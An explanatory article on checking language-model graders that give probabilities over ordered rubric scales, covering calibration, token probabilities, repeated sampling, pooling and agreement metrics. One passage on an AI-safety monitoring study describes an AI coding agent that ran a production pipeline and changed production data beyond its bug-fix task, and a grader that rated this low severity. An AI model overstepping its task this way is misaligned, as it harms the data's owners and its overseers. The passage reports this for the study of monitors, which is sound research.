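# Verifying language-model graders that give probabilities on ordered severity and quality scales

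## What does it mean to verify a grader that gives probabilities?

A language model is the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and a language-model grader is one that reads an item and assigns it a level on a scale. The item may be an answer to a question, a summary, an essay or the record of what another AI system did. Papers often call such a grader an "LLM (large language model) judge". These graders are fast and cheap, and a developer can change the grading criteria by rewriting the instructions. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the practice as a default for evaluating work from translation to dialogue.

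Many graders can give a probability for each level instead of a single grade. Verifying such a grader means comparing its probabilities for many items with the grades that human raters or another trusted procedure gave those items. The methods come mostly from meteorology, where people have argued about how to check forecasts since the 1880s.

### Rubrics and ordered scales

A rubric is a written grading guide that lists the levels and describes what an item must be like to earn each one. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) describes an examination as a store of judgements someone has already made about what a good answer contains and how many points each part is worth. In its experiment, small models with a rubric gave the same scores as the most expensive models. Without the rubric, scores rose and the graders agreed less.

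A simple rubric for the quality of an answer might run from 1 to 5:

| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong, or does not address the question |
| 2 | Mostly wrong, with something usable |
| 3 | Partly correct, with an important gap |
| 4 | Correct, with a minor fault |
| 5 | Correct, complete and clear |

Other rubrics measure harm. *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, used a severity scale from 1 ("no issue") to 10 (catastrophic and irreversible harm to an organisation). Sixteen models graded records of sessions in which an AI agent wrote code. In one session, the agent's task was only to fix a bug and write tests, but it also ran a full production pipeline and made changes to production data that would be hard to reverse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the session 2, citing the correct fix and the pipeline's clean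 finish. Claude Opus 4.8 gave it a 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro a 6 and GPT-5.5 a 7.

Both scales are ordered, so a quality grade of 4 is better than a 3 and a severity of 9 is worse than an 8, but the steps between grades need not be equal. In the quality rubric, the step from 4 to 5 is a matter of polish, while the step from 2 to 3 separates a bad answer from a half-good one. A 4 out of 5 is also not simply equivalent to an 8 out of 10. Li and colleagues had six models grade the same items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, and then rescaled the results. Each model's grades agreed well across the scales on fairly objective tasks, such as judging how similar two sentences are, but the agreement dropped substantially when the models graded the quality of dialogue and summaries.

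Some graders only choose the better of two answers. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) distinguishes this pairwise ranking from pointwise scoring, in which the grader scores one item at a time. Only pointwise scoring assigns an item a level on the scale.

Checking a grader requires a second grade for each item, called the reference grade, which usually comes from one or more human raters. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three independent raters scored a sample of submissions with the same rubrics as the model grader, and the researchers compared the grader with the raters' consensus.

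### One answer, graded twice

Suppose a grader reads an answer and returns "4". We then ask it to grade the same answer with a probability for each level, and it returns the following.

| Level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

These five numbers are the grader's predictive distribution for the answer, and they sum to 1. Level 4 is still the most probable, so the distribution is consistent with the single grade. Unlike the single grade, it also shows that the probability of a 4 is below one half and that a 5 is a little more probable than a 3.

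Because the levels are ordered, it is useful to add up their probabilities from the lowest level. A cut is a boundary between two adjacent levels, so five levels have four cuts. For each cut, we can ask whether the reference grade lies below it. The grader's probability of "yes" is the cumulative probability at that cut. If *p*₁ is the probability of level 1, *p*₂ that of level 2 and so on, the cumulative probability at cut *k* is *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ.

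| Cut | Question about the reference grade | Sum | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 1 and 2 | Is it 1? | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Between 2 and 3 | Is it 2 or lower? | 0.02 + 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Between 3 and 4 | Is it 3 or lower? | 0.02 + 0.08 + 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Between 4 and 5 | Is it 4 or lower? | 0.02 + 0.08 + 0.20 + 0.45 | 0.75 |

The table doesn't need a fifth row because every grade is 5 or lower. The plain "4" fits the same format if we read it as a probability of 1 on level 4, which makes its cumulative probabilities 0, 0, 0 and 1. Read this way, a single grade amounts to complete certainty at every cut.

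The sums preserve information about order that is missing from the probability of the most likely level. Another grader might give the same answer a distribution of 0.25, 0.20, 0.08, 0.45 and 0.02. Like the original grader, it gives level 4 the highest probability, 0.45, but its cumulative probability at the cut between 2 and 3 is 0.45 rather than 0.10. That difference matters most to anyone who plans to reject answers graded 2 or lower. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) applies the ranked probability score, which is calculated from these cumulative probabilities, to a model's probabilities over four ordered labels.

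The same arithmetic applies to longer scales. A severity scale from 1 to 10 has nine cuts, and setting a threshold for action means picking one of them. Apollo Research gives the example of counting every grade of 7 or higher as a detection, which uses the cut between 6 and 7.

### Why a distribution over grades is a forecast

The example grader gave a cumulative probability of 0.30 at the cut between 3 and 4, which leaves 0.70 for levels 4 and 5. "A 70% chance that the reference grade is 4 or 5" has the same form as "a 70% chance of rain". Both assign a probability to a yes-or-no event before the forecaster knows the result. The reference grade may already be recorded, as long as the grader has not seen it.

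In the United States, a chance of rain is the probability that at least 0.01 inch of precipitation falls at a specific place during the forecast period. Wilks gives this definition in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts* and notes that the public and even some forecasters have misunderstood it. In NPR's *Confusion with a Chance of Clarity* (2014), meteorologist Jason Samenow of The Washington Post said that a 20% chance means measurable rain in two of every ten similar weather situations.

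A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and so on for every probability the forecaster uses. To check the grader at 70%, we collect all the answers to which it gave a 70% chance of a 4 or 5 and count how many have a reference grade of 4 or 5. If the grader is calibrated, about 70% of them will.

One answer is not enough to show whether a grader's probabilities are good. If the answer in the example has a reference grade of 3, the grader had put the chance of a 3 or lower at 30%, and events with a 30% chance happen often. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by a working group linked to the World Meteorological Organization, says that a single probability forecast is difficult to verify, so meteorologists verify sets of them. The guide defines verification as assessing the quality of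 a forecast by comparing it with what occurred, or with a good estimate of it. It also says that any forecast over *K* categories can be broken into *K* − 1 yes-or-no questions, as the cuts do for a rubric.

The survey *Probability forecasting in meteorology* described the field as unique in the size of the sets of probability forecasts that had been evaluated in detail. The US Weather Bureau made chance-of-rain forecasts official and nationwide in 1965, and Wilks cites an evaluation with samples of about 12,000 forecasts from half a year in 1980. Few users of model graders have nearly that many reference grades, but they can use the same verification tools.

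### Being right, being calibrated and being informative

In 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 experimental forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado". As Murphy (1996) recounts in *The Finley Affair*, 96.6% of them were correct. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

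Finley's forecasts were still more useful than Gilbert's imaginary ones. Tornadoes followed 28 of Finley's 100 tornado forecasts (28%) but only 23 of his other 2,703 forecasts (under 1%). Although he was right less often than a forecaster who always said "no tornado", his forecasts were informative in the sense that they separated dangerous occasions from safe ones.

A forecaster who gives probabilities can also give the same forecast every time. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) discusses ten occasions, on three of which it rained. Brier wrote that a forecaster with no skill at distinguishing one occasion from another should forecast a 0.3 chance of rain every time. This is a base-rate forecast, which meteorologists call climatology. For a rubric, a base-rate forecast gives every item the same distribution, equal to the overall frequencies of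 the reference grades. It is perfectly calibrated on the items used to compute those frequencies, but it contains no information about any particular item.

Suppose 60 of 100 answers have a reference grade of 4 or 5, and three graders each give every answer a probability of having one of those grades.

- Grader A gives 60% for all 100 answers. It is calibrated and uninformative.
- Grader B gives 90% for 50 answers, of which 45 have a 4 or 5, and 30% for the other 50, of which 15 do. It is calibrated and informative.
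- Grader C divides the answers into the same two groups of 50 as B, but gives them 99% and 60%. It is as informative as B and badly calibrated.

If we turn every probability above 50% into a "yes" and the rest into a "no", B judges 80 answers correctly. A and C say "yes" every time and judge 60 correctly. A and C therefore have the same accuracy, although A gives only the base rate and C sorts the answers as well as B does. Someone who knew C's record could recover B's forecasts by reading C's 99% as 90% and its 60% as 30%, but no such correction would improve A's forecasts.

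Real forecasters show the same faults to varying degrees. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, checked 14 months of forecasts for 42 places in the United States. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, which it did 4,930 times, rain fell only 5.5% of the time. Users could take same-day forecasts of 40% or more at face value, except those of 100%. So calibration can be good in one part of the range and poor in another, and a single average would hide the difference.

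*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a starker example from November 2026, in which a language model chose open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, and estimated its chance of resolving each. Over the 87 problems in the main analysis, its average estimate was 62%, which implies about 54 successes, but it had only nine. Even so, a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The estimates were far too high to use as probabilities, but they were a reasonable guide to which problems to try first.

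These estimates concerned the model's own work. Grading someone else's work is a different task, but there is no more reason to trust the model's probabilities there. *CORDIAL* (Wang, Wang and Halgamuge, 2026) describes a model's distribution over an ordered scale as a noisy measurement that can be compressed, exaggerated or consistently biased in one direction.

### Where the analogy with weather weakens

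Rain can be measured with a gauge, though the gauge may be faulty or in the wrong place. Bickel and Kim dropped eight of their original 50 locations because the nearest weather station was more than ten miles away. But according to JWGFVR, meteorologists mostly ignore observation errors, which is acceptable when those errors are much smaller than the expected forecast errors.

A reference grade is itself a judgement. Li and colleagues averaged the grades of twelve graduate students to get the human grade for each item. Twelve other people might have produced a different average, and no instrument exists that could show which average was closer to the truth. Human raters often disagree about the right grade, sometimes by as much as the grader's error.

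A grader's 70% probability of a 4 or 5 is a prediction about how a particular set of raters will apply a particular rubric. If a stricter panel replaces the old one, a calibrated grader can become miscalibrated even though neither the grader nor the answers have changed. A verification result therefore applies to the grader and the source of the reference grades together, and it is hard to interpret without a description of both.

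The problem is worse when the reference grades come from other models. Apollo Research produced its reference severities with a pipeline of several models, which were told what failure the researchers had inserted into each session. The researchers refined the pipeline until it matched their intuitions in 99 of 100 cases they reviewed by hand. They still warn that this is circular, because a grader scores well by agreeing with the pipeline, whether or not the pipeline is right. The reference severity for the agent that ran the production pipeline without permission was 8, so GPT-5.5's grade of 7 counts as an error of one level, even though the researchers thought either grade was justifiable.

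## Where do a grader's probabilities come from?

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. Before each step, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit makes a token more likely. If the next token is the grade, the logits determine a probability distribution over the levels.

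A user who cannot see the logits can run the grader many times and count the grades, ask the model to state its probabilities, or pool the grades of several models. These methods can give different distributions for the same answer because they measure different things.

### Probabilities for the grade tokens

Suppose the prompt asks for a grade from 1 to 5 and nothing else. If *z*ₖ is the logit of the token for level *k*, the probability of that level is

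*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*₅)).

This is the softmax function, applied only to the valid levels. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) uses it to get a grader's distribution without generating any text. The logits below produce the example grader's distribution.

| Level | Logit *z* | exp(*z*) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 4.0 | 0.08 |
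| 3 | 2.30 | 10.0 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 3.11 | 22.4 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 12.6 | 0.25 |
| Sum | | 50.0 | 1.00 |

The vocabulary also contains tokens that are not grades, such as "The" or a line break. If those have 10% of the probability, the token "4" has a probability of 0.405. Dividing by the five grades' total of 0.90 brings it back to 0.45, and the softmax over valid levels does this automatically. But renormalising can hide the fact that most of the probability was on other tokens, which means the model was about to write something other than a grade. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) got no usable token probabilities from Prometheus, a model trained specifically for grading, because it did not follow a prompt that asked for a bare number.

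The spread of a token distribution describes how much the model's next token would vary for a given prompt. It need not match how human raters would split across the scale, and it is often very narrow. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had three open models give yes-or-no verdicts on their own solutions to mathematics problems. Depending on the model and problem set, between 68% and 96% of the "yes" probabilities were within 0.02 of 0 or 1.

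### Reading the right tokens

Some labels take more than one token. *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes "SUPPORTS" as "S", "UPPORT" and "S". The probability of such a label is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Looking only at the first token can mislead, because the most likely first token sometimes belongs to a label that is not the most likely overall.

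On a scale from 1 to 10, a program that reads only the first token of the grade can confuse the highest grade with the lowest, because some models write 10 as two tokens, "1" and "0". Suppose a harm grader gives 10, the catastrophic level, a probability of 60%. The program would report at least a 60% probability of 1, which means "no issue".

The way a model splits numbers into tokens might explain an odd result in the study by Girrbach and colleagues. They averaged the grades from 0 to 10, weighted by their token probabilities, and compared the averages with reference ratings from seven sources. For Llama 3.3 70B the mean correlation was 0.60, almost the same as for the grades the model wrote out. For Qwen3 32B it was 0.16, against 0.55 for written grades. The researchers attributed Qwen's low correlation to badly calibrated logits. But Qwen's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits,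 while Llama 3's keeps "10" as one token. If the calculation used only one token per grade, it counted Qwen's 10s as 1s.

Matching tokens to labels also requires care. Gulati and Wunder found that a naive search for tokens beginning with "no" matched 765 entries in one model's vocabulary, including "not" and "November". The extra matches hardly changed their results, because those tokens had almost no probability where the model gave its verdict.

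Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of its logits. Commercial interfaces show less, typically only the log probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens. These limits change. In mid-2025, *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reported a maximum of five tokens for ChatGPT and none for Gemini, while *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) obtained 20 from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

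A cap of 20 tokens is harmless for a yes-or-no verdict. When Gulati and Wunder imposed one, the chance that a correct solution outscored an incorrect one changed by less than 0.0001. Caps are a bigger problem for longer scales, because five tokens cannot cover ten levels. The missing levels are always the improbable ones, which may matter most on a severity scale. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* assigns each missing level a probability of 0.00001. This is a reasonable convention, but the value is not an estimate, so it can't be used to judge how likely a rare grade is.

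### When reasoning settles the grade

Many prompts ask the grader to explain its reasoning before it gives a grade, a practice called chain-of-thought. The reasoning may contain other digits, as in "Step 2", so the usual way to find the grade is to look for a fixed phrase such as "Score:" and read the next digit.

The larger problem is that the grader's reasoning can decide the grade before the grade token appears. Suppose that in 60% of runs the grader's explanation mentions only a minor fault, and it then gives a 4 with near certainty. In the other 40%, the explanation mentions an important gap, and the grader gives a 3 with near certainty. The overall distribution is 60% for a 4 and 40% for a 3, but the token probabilities from any one run put nearly all the weight on a single grade because they are conditional on that run's explanation. To estimate the overall distribution, we need to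 sample several explanations and average the token probabilities that follow them.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how reasoning affects the spread of a grader's distribution on a scale from 1 to 9. When GPT-4o scored answers from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known preference, the standard deviation of its distribution averaged about 0.8 levels without reasoning and 0.3 with it. Reasoning also narrowed the spread for Llama 3.1 8B, on both datasets and in every prompt format they measured.

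Reasoning narrowed the distributions, but in most cases it seems not to have removed real doubt. When the researchers used the mean of the distribution to decide which of two answers was better, graders that scored the answers without reasoning did better in 30 of 40 comparisons. Reasoning helped the smaller models when they had to name the better answer directly instead of scoring both. The study used models from 2024 or earlier with short explanations, so its results may not apply to models trained to reason at length.

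Some of those newer models always reason before giving a verdict. *SLMJury* (2026) tested such models with a limit of ten tokens, and they used all ten before reaching a verdict. A single run of such a grader gives only the distribution after one chain of reasoning.

### Frequencies over repeated runs

Running the grader repeatedly on the same item gives an estimate of its probabilities and needs no special access, only money for the extra runs. If 45 of 100 runs give a 4, the estimated probability of a 4 is 0.45. The runs must involve some randomness, because a grader that always picks the most likely token will give nearly the same grade every time.

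Girrbach and colleagues took 5,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, and had each of 12 models grade every response ten times. They measured how often a grade matched the model's most frequent grade for that response. The steadiest models, such as Selene 70B, matched it 70% to 80% of the time, while Prometheus 7B and Llama 8B matched it 40% to 50% of the time.

The researchers treat this variation as unreliability, and it is for anyone who runs the grader once and keeps the result. But a predictive distribution can be estimated from the same variation. The example grader gives a 4 with a probability of 0.45, so repeated runs would match its most frequent grade only 45% of the time. That would be right if the reference grades of such answers were equally varied, so we can't tell from low agreement between runs whether the spread is justified.

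Without reasoning, the frequencies approach the token probabilities as the number of runs grows, provided the sampling settings don't change those probabilities. They often do. The main setting is the temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. Girrbach and colleagues used 0.7, which would raise the example grader's probability of a 4 from 0.45 to 0.54 and cut its probability of a 1 from 0.02 to 0.006. Another common setting, top-p, discards the least likely tokens. At the value of 0.95 that *SLMJury* used for its reasoning models, the example grader would never give a 1, because the other four levels already account for 98% of the probability.

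When a grader reasons before giving a grade, repeated runs have an advantage over the token probabilities from a single run, because each run can follow a different line of reasoning. But the runs still share the model's biases. A grader that is too generous will be too generous in every run, so the spread of its grades will not reveal the bias.

The number of runs also limits how detailed the probabilities can be. Ten runs give probabilities in steps of 0.1, and a level with a true probability of 0.02 will be absent from about 82% of sets of ten runs. Using few runs also biases the scores used in verification.

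### Probabilities stated in words

The simplest method is to prompt the grader to return five numbers that sum to 1, which can be done in any chat interface. The model writes these numbers as part of its text, so their spread shows the uncertainty the model states, which may not match how its grades would vary over many runs. The numbers may also fail to sum to 1, or the reply may not contain usable numbers.

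Studies disagree about whether stated probabilities are worse than token probabilities. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* cites work on health questions in which token probabilities were more accurate, especially for smaller models. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, got a different result when they asked models for the probability that one of two answers was better. They had ten reference votes for each pair and measured the squared gap between a model's probability and the share of votes for that answer.

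| Source of the probability | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, without reasoning | 0.126 | 0.182 |
| Stated, after reasoning | 0.107 | 0.157 |
| Frequency over 10 runs | 0.125 | 0.192 |
| Frequency over 30 runs | 0.122 | 0.184 |
| Token probabilities | 0.116 | 0.178 |

Both models came closest when they reasoned first and then stated a probability. Reasoning narrows a token distribution but does not have to narrow a stated one, since a model can conclude that the case is doubtful and then write 0.6.

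### Pooled grades from several models

A distribution can also come from several graders. If each returns only a grade, the pooled probability of a level is the share of graders that chose it. The four models that graded the unauthorised production run gave it 2, 5, 6 and 7, so each of those levels would get a probability of 0.25. If each grader returns a distribution, we can average them level by level. Pooling single grades requires only ordinary access to each model, but it takes several calls per item.

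The spread of a pooled distribution combines disagreement between the models with the uncertainty in each model's distribution. Suppose one grader puts all its probability on 3 and another puts all of its probability on 5. The pool puts 0.5 on each level. Two graders that each put 0.5 on 3 and 0.5 on 5 produce the same pool, even though their distributions are identical. The separate distributions are therefore worth keeping.

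Pooling fails when the models make the same mistakes. Models trained on similar text may all miss the same fault, and their agreement then looks like certainty. A small pool also gives coarse probabilities, and one unusually strict model can shift them a lot.

Many users pool graders to get a steadier score, then discard the spread. *XDomainBench* (2026), a test of scientific reasoning, averages the scores of three grader calls, which may use different models or prompts, and marks an answer correct if the average reaches a threshold. Scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 have the same average as 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0, so a reader cannot tell shared doubt from sharp disagreement by looking at the final mark.

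### What the most likely grade discards

Most users keep only the most likely grade, the mode of the distribution. A common alternative is the mean, which weights each level by its probability. The example grader's mode is 4 and its mean is 3.83. If the same grader gave another answer probabilities of 0.02, 0.08, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.35, the mode would again be 4 but the mean would be 4.03. The second answer would therefore rank higher by mean but tie with the first by mode.

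Wang, Zhang and Choi compared the two summaries using four graders, several prompt formats and answer pairs with known preferences. A correct choice earned one point and a tie half a point. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. When the graders scored RewardBench answers one at a time without reasoning, using the mean raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%.

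Most of the mean's gain over the mode comes from ties. The two answers in a pair had the same mode for 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with Llama. In those pairs, the better answer had the higher mean about 70% of the time. In the remaining pairs, the mean and the mode were about equally accurate.

Taking the mean assumes equal steps between levels, which an ordered scale does not guarantee. Wang, Zhang and Choi also tried a method that needs only the order. It takes the probability that a grade drawn from the first answer's distribution is higher than one drawn from the second's, and subtracts the probability that it is lower. With GPT-4o, this method was 87.8% accurate, so it gave almost all of the benefit without assuming equal steps.

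*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a general argument against using the mode. A distribution with 0.9 on level 4 and 0.1 on level 3 has the same mode as one with 0.6 on level 4 and 0.4 on level 3, although the second is much less certain. The mean distinguishes them, at 3.9 for the first and 3.6 for the second. The proof covers any two levels and any two different probabilities below one half for the less likely level.

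The argument is correct, but it applies to the mean too. A distribution with all its probability on level 3 has a mean of 3, and so does one split equally between levels 1 and 5. Any single number loses such differences, which is a reason to verify the whole distribution.

TrustJudge is a grading method that asks for a score on a finer scale, usually of 100 levels, averages the possible scores weighted by their token probabilities, and converts the result back to the original scale. It is meant to reduce conflicts in which a grader scores one answer higher but does not prefer it in a direct comparison. With Llama 3.1 70B, the share of conflicting pairs fell from 23.3% to 14.9%. Part of that drop comes from how conflicts are defined, because equal scores also count as a conflict when the direct comparison has a winner, and averaged scores are rarely equal. The scores became only slightly more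 accurate, if at all. Across four graders, TrustJudge was closer to the reference score than the plain 1-to-5 grade in 45% to 57% of cases.

The researchers collected the 20 most likely tokens, so they could have had probabilities for at most 20 of the 100 levels. They describe converting probabilities to logits before the softmax, but their printed formula applies the exponential to the probabilities themselves. Reusing the formula as printed would flatten every distribution. For instance, the example grader's 0.45 for level 4 would become 0.25, and its 0.02 for level 1 would become 0.17.

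### Training a grader to give distributions

Developers can also train a grader to produce the distribution they want. Li, Li and colleagues tried two ways of training models to state the probability that one answer is better than another. In the first, they collected ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs of answers and trained the model to write the share of votes. In the second, they collected one vote on each of 50,000 pairs and used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely.

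The reward was 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the vote went to that answer and 0 otherwise. A single vote doesn't reveal the right probability, but the average reward is highest when the model states it. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. For example, if 70% of voters prefer the answer, a model that states 0.7 gets an average reward of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for stating 1 and 0.75 for stating 0.5.

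For Gemma 2 9B, the squared gap fell from 0.126 for the probabilities the untrained model stated to 0.097 with the first method and 0.076 with the second. Training on many pairs with one vote each therefore worked better than training on fewer pairs with ten votes each. A much simpler correction, rescaling the untrained model's logits by one fitted number, reduced the gap to 0.084, a better result than the first method's. All the votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers told to answer as various invented people. The trained models thus learned to predict how Gemini's votes would divide, which may differ from how people's would.

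Other researchers train graders on human ratings. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains a model so that its distribution over grades matches the distribution of human annotators' ratings. Lyu and colleagues leave the model's parameters unchanged and train a small component that adjusts the model's internal state at one layer while it grades. For ordered scales, they use the ranked probability score to score the resulting distribution against each rater's grade separately. When raters disagree, the distribution scores best if it matches the proportion of raters who chose each level, so the trained grader's spread represents disagreement among people.

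The method was tested on 14 sets of human judgements, 11 of them on ordered scales. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.83 for distributions with no overlap. For Qwen2.5 7B, the average distance from the human ratings fell from 0.565 to 0.352, while the best method that only corrected the model's output reached 0.377. Retraining the model brought the distributions somewhat closer to the human ones, but required adjusting about 88 times as many parameters.

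## What do accuracy and agreement metrics leave out?

Most studies of model graders compare one grade per item with a reference grade and report one or two measures of agreement. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a research synthesis, found that quadratic weighted kappa was the most common measure, followed by Pearson's and Spearman's correlations. These statistics measure different things, and none of them uses the probabilities behind a grade.

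### Five ways to compare two sets of grades

The table below shows grades for six answers on the 1-to-5 quality rubric. The last two rows give the answers' ranks from lowest to highest grade, with tied answers sharing the average of their ranks.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference grade | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Grader's grade | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Gap | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
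| Rank by reference grade | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Rank by grader's grade | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

**Exact-match accuracy** is the share of items on which the two grades are identical, here 3/6 = 0.50. An error of one level lowers it as much as an error of four. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) also reports adjacent agreement, which accepts any grade within one level of the reference. Adjacent agreement here is 6/6 = 1.00.

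**Mean absolute error** is the average size of the gap: (1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/6 = 0.50 levels. Averaging the gaps with their signs gives the mean bias, here −1/6 ≈ −0.17, so the grader is slightly strict. *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026) reports both, since errors in opposite directions cancel in the bias but not in the absolute error.

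**Quadratic weighted kappa** compares the grader's squared errors with the squared errors we would expect if someone shuffled its grades among the answers:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap) / (average squared gap after shuffling).

The average squared gap is 3/6 = 0.50. To get the shuffled average, we pair each of the six reference grades with each of the grader's six grades, which gives 36 pairs with an average squared gap of 2.83. Kappa is therefore 1 − 0.50/2.83 = 0.82. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Because the gaps are squared, one error of two levels adds as much to the average squared gap as four errors of one level.

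**Spearman correlation** is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two rows of ranks. If *r* and *s* are an answer's two ranks, measured from their average of 3.5, the correlation is

ρ = Σ*rs* / √(Σ*r*² × Σ*s*²) = 13.5 / √(16.5 × 15.5) = 0.84.

It is 1 if both sets of grades put the answers in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite.

**Pair accuracy** is the grader's average score over all pairs of answers with different reference grades. The grader scores 1 for putting a pair in the right order, 0 for the wrong order and ½ for a tie. Thirteen of the 15 pairs have different reference grades. The grader orders ten correctly and ties the other three, so its pair accuracy is (10 + 1.5)/13 = 0.88.

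The same six grades have an accuracy of 0.50, which sounds poor, and a kappa of 0.82, which sounds excellent. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* gives a rule of thumb that a kappa above 0.70 is generally acceptable for automated scoring and one above 0.80 indicates strong agreement.

Such thresholds are risky because kappa also depends on how varied the answers are. If the reference grades had been 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4 and the grader had made the same errors in the same order, its accuracy and mean absolute error would still be 0.50. Its kappa would be only 0.40, because shuffling the grades adds less error when the answers are alike. *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, by Albatarni and Elsayed, uses real and synthetic data to show that kappa can be unstable or misleading, depending on the number of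 essays, the balance of grades and the range of the scale.

### Which decisions each measure suits

| Measure | A decision it suits |
|---|---|
| Exact-match accuracy | Whether to use the grades as they are, when every wrong level is equally costly |
| Mean absolute error | Which of several graders comes closest to the reference grades on the same items |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | Whether a grader agrees with a human rater as well as a second human does, when large errors matter most |
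| Spearman correlation | Whether to sort a whole collection by the grader's grades |
| Pair accuracy | Whether to let the grader choose the better of two answers |

Someone who wants to find the 50 worst of 1,000 answers can sort them by grade and take the bottom 50. A grader that is always two levels too strict will produce the same bottom 50 as an unbiased one, as long as the scale has room for its low grades. But if it gives 200 answers the lowest grade, sorting can't identify the worst 50 among them.

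A grader also has to correctly order the items the user will choose between. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied GPT-5's scores, from 0 to 100, for four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Their correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the highest-scored answer to each prompt achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts, such as prompts that all the models answered badly, which don't help a user choose between answers to one prompt. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores, so about two thirds of the comparisons between similar answers were ties.

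A grader can rank answers perfectly and still miscount how many reach a threshold. For example, a strict grader that gives a 3 to answers that deserve a 4 will undercount the answers at 4 or above. Kappa responds to this kind of shift, but sometimes only weakly. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives an example in which a human marks 50 of 100 answers as meeting a criterion and the grader marks 60. The correlation between their verdicts is 0.408 and kappa is 0.400, so overcounting by ten answers puts kappa only 0.008 below the correlation.

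Kappa also does not show the direction of the errors. Its value stays the same if we swap the number of answers the grader wrongly accepts with the number it wrongly rejects. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a grader checked whether responses contained the elements on a list. It accepted 10.4% of the elements that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. More responses would therefore reach a given pass mark with its scores than with the reference grades.

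### Confidence and the position of the scale

All five measures are calculated from one grade per item and don't take into account the probability the grader gave it. The example grader matched the reference grade on three of the six answers. A probability of about 0.5 on each of its grades would have matched that accuracy, while a probability of 0.99 on each would have been badly overconfident. All five measures would be the same in both cases, because the grades in the table would be the same.

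Using the mean of each distribution instead of its most likely grade still reduces the distribution to one number. Checking a grader's confidence requires a measure computed from the probabilities, such as expected calibration error or the ranked probability score. The ranked probability score equals the absolute error when a grader puts all its probability on one level.

Spearman correlation and pair accuracy also do not measure where the grades lie on the scale. Adding 2 to every grade, or doubling the distances between them, leaves both measures unchanged. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) illustrates the consequences with a worker with paralegal experience who rates five AI-drafted case summaries on a nine-point scale. A rating of 7 or more means the summary is usable without edits.

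| Summary | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Grader | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

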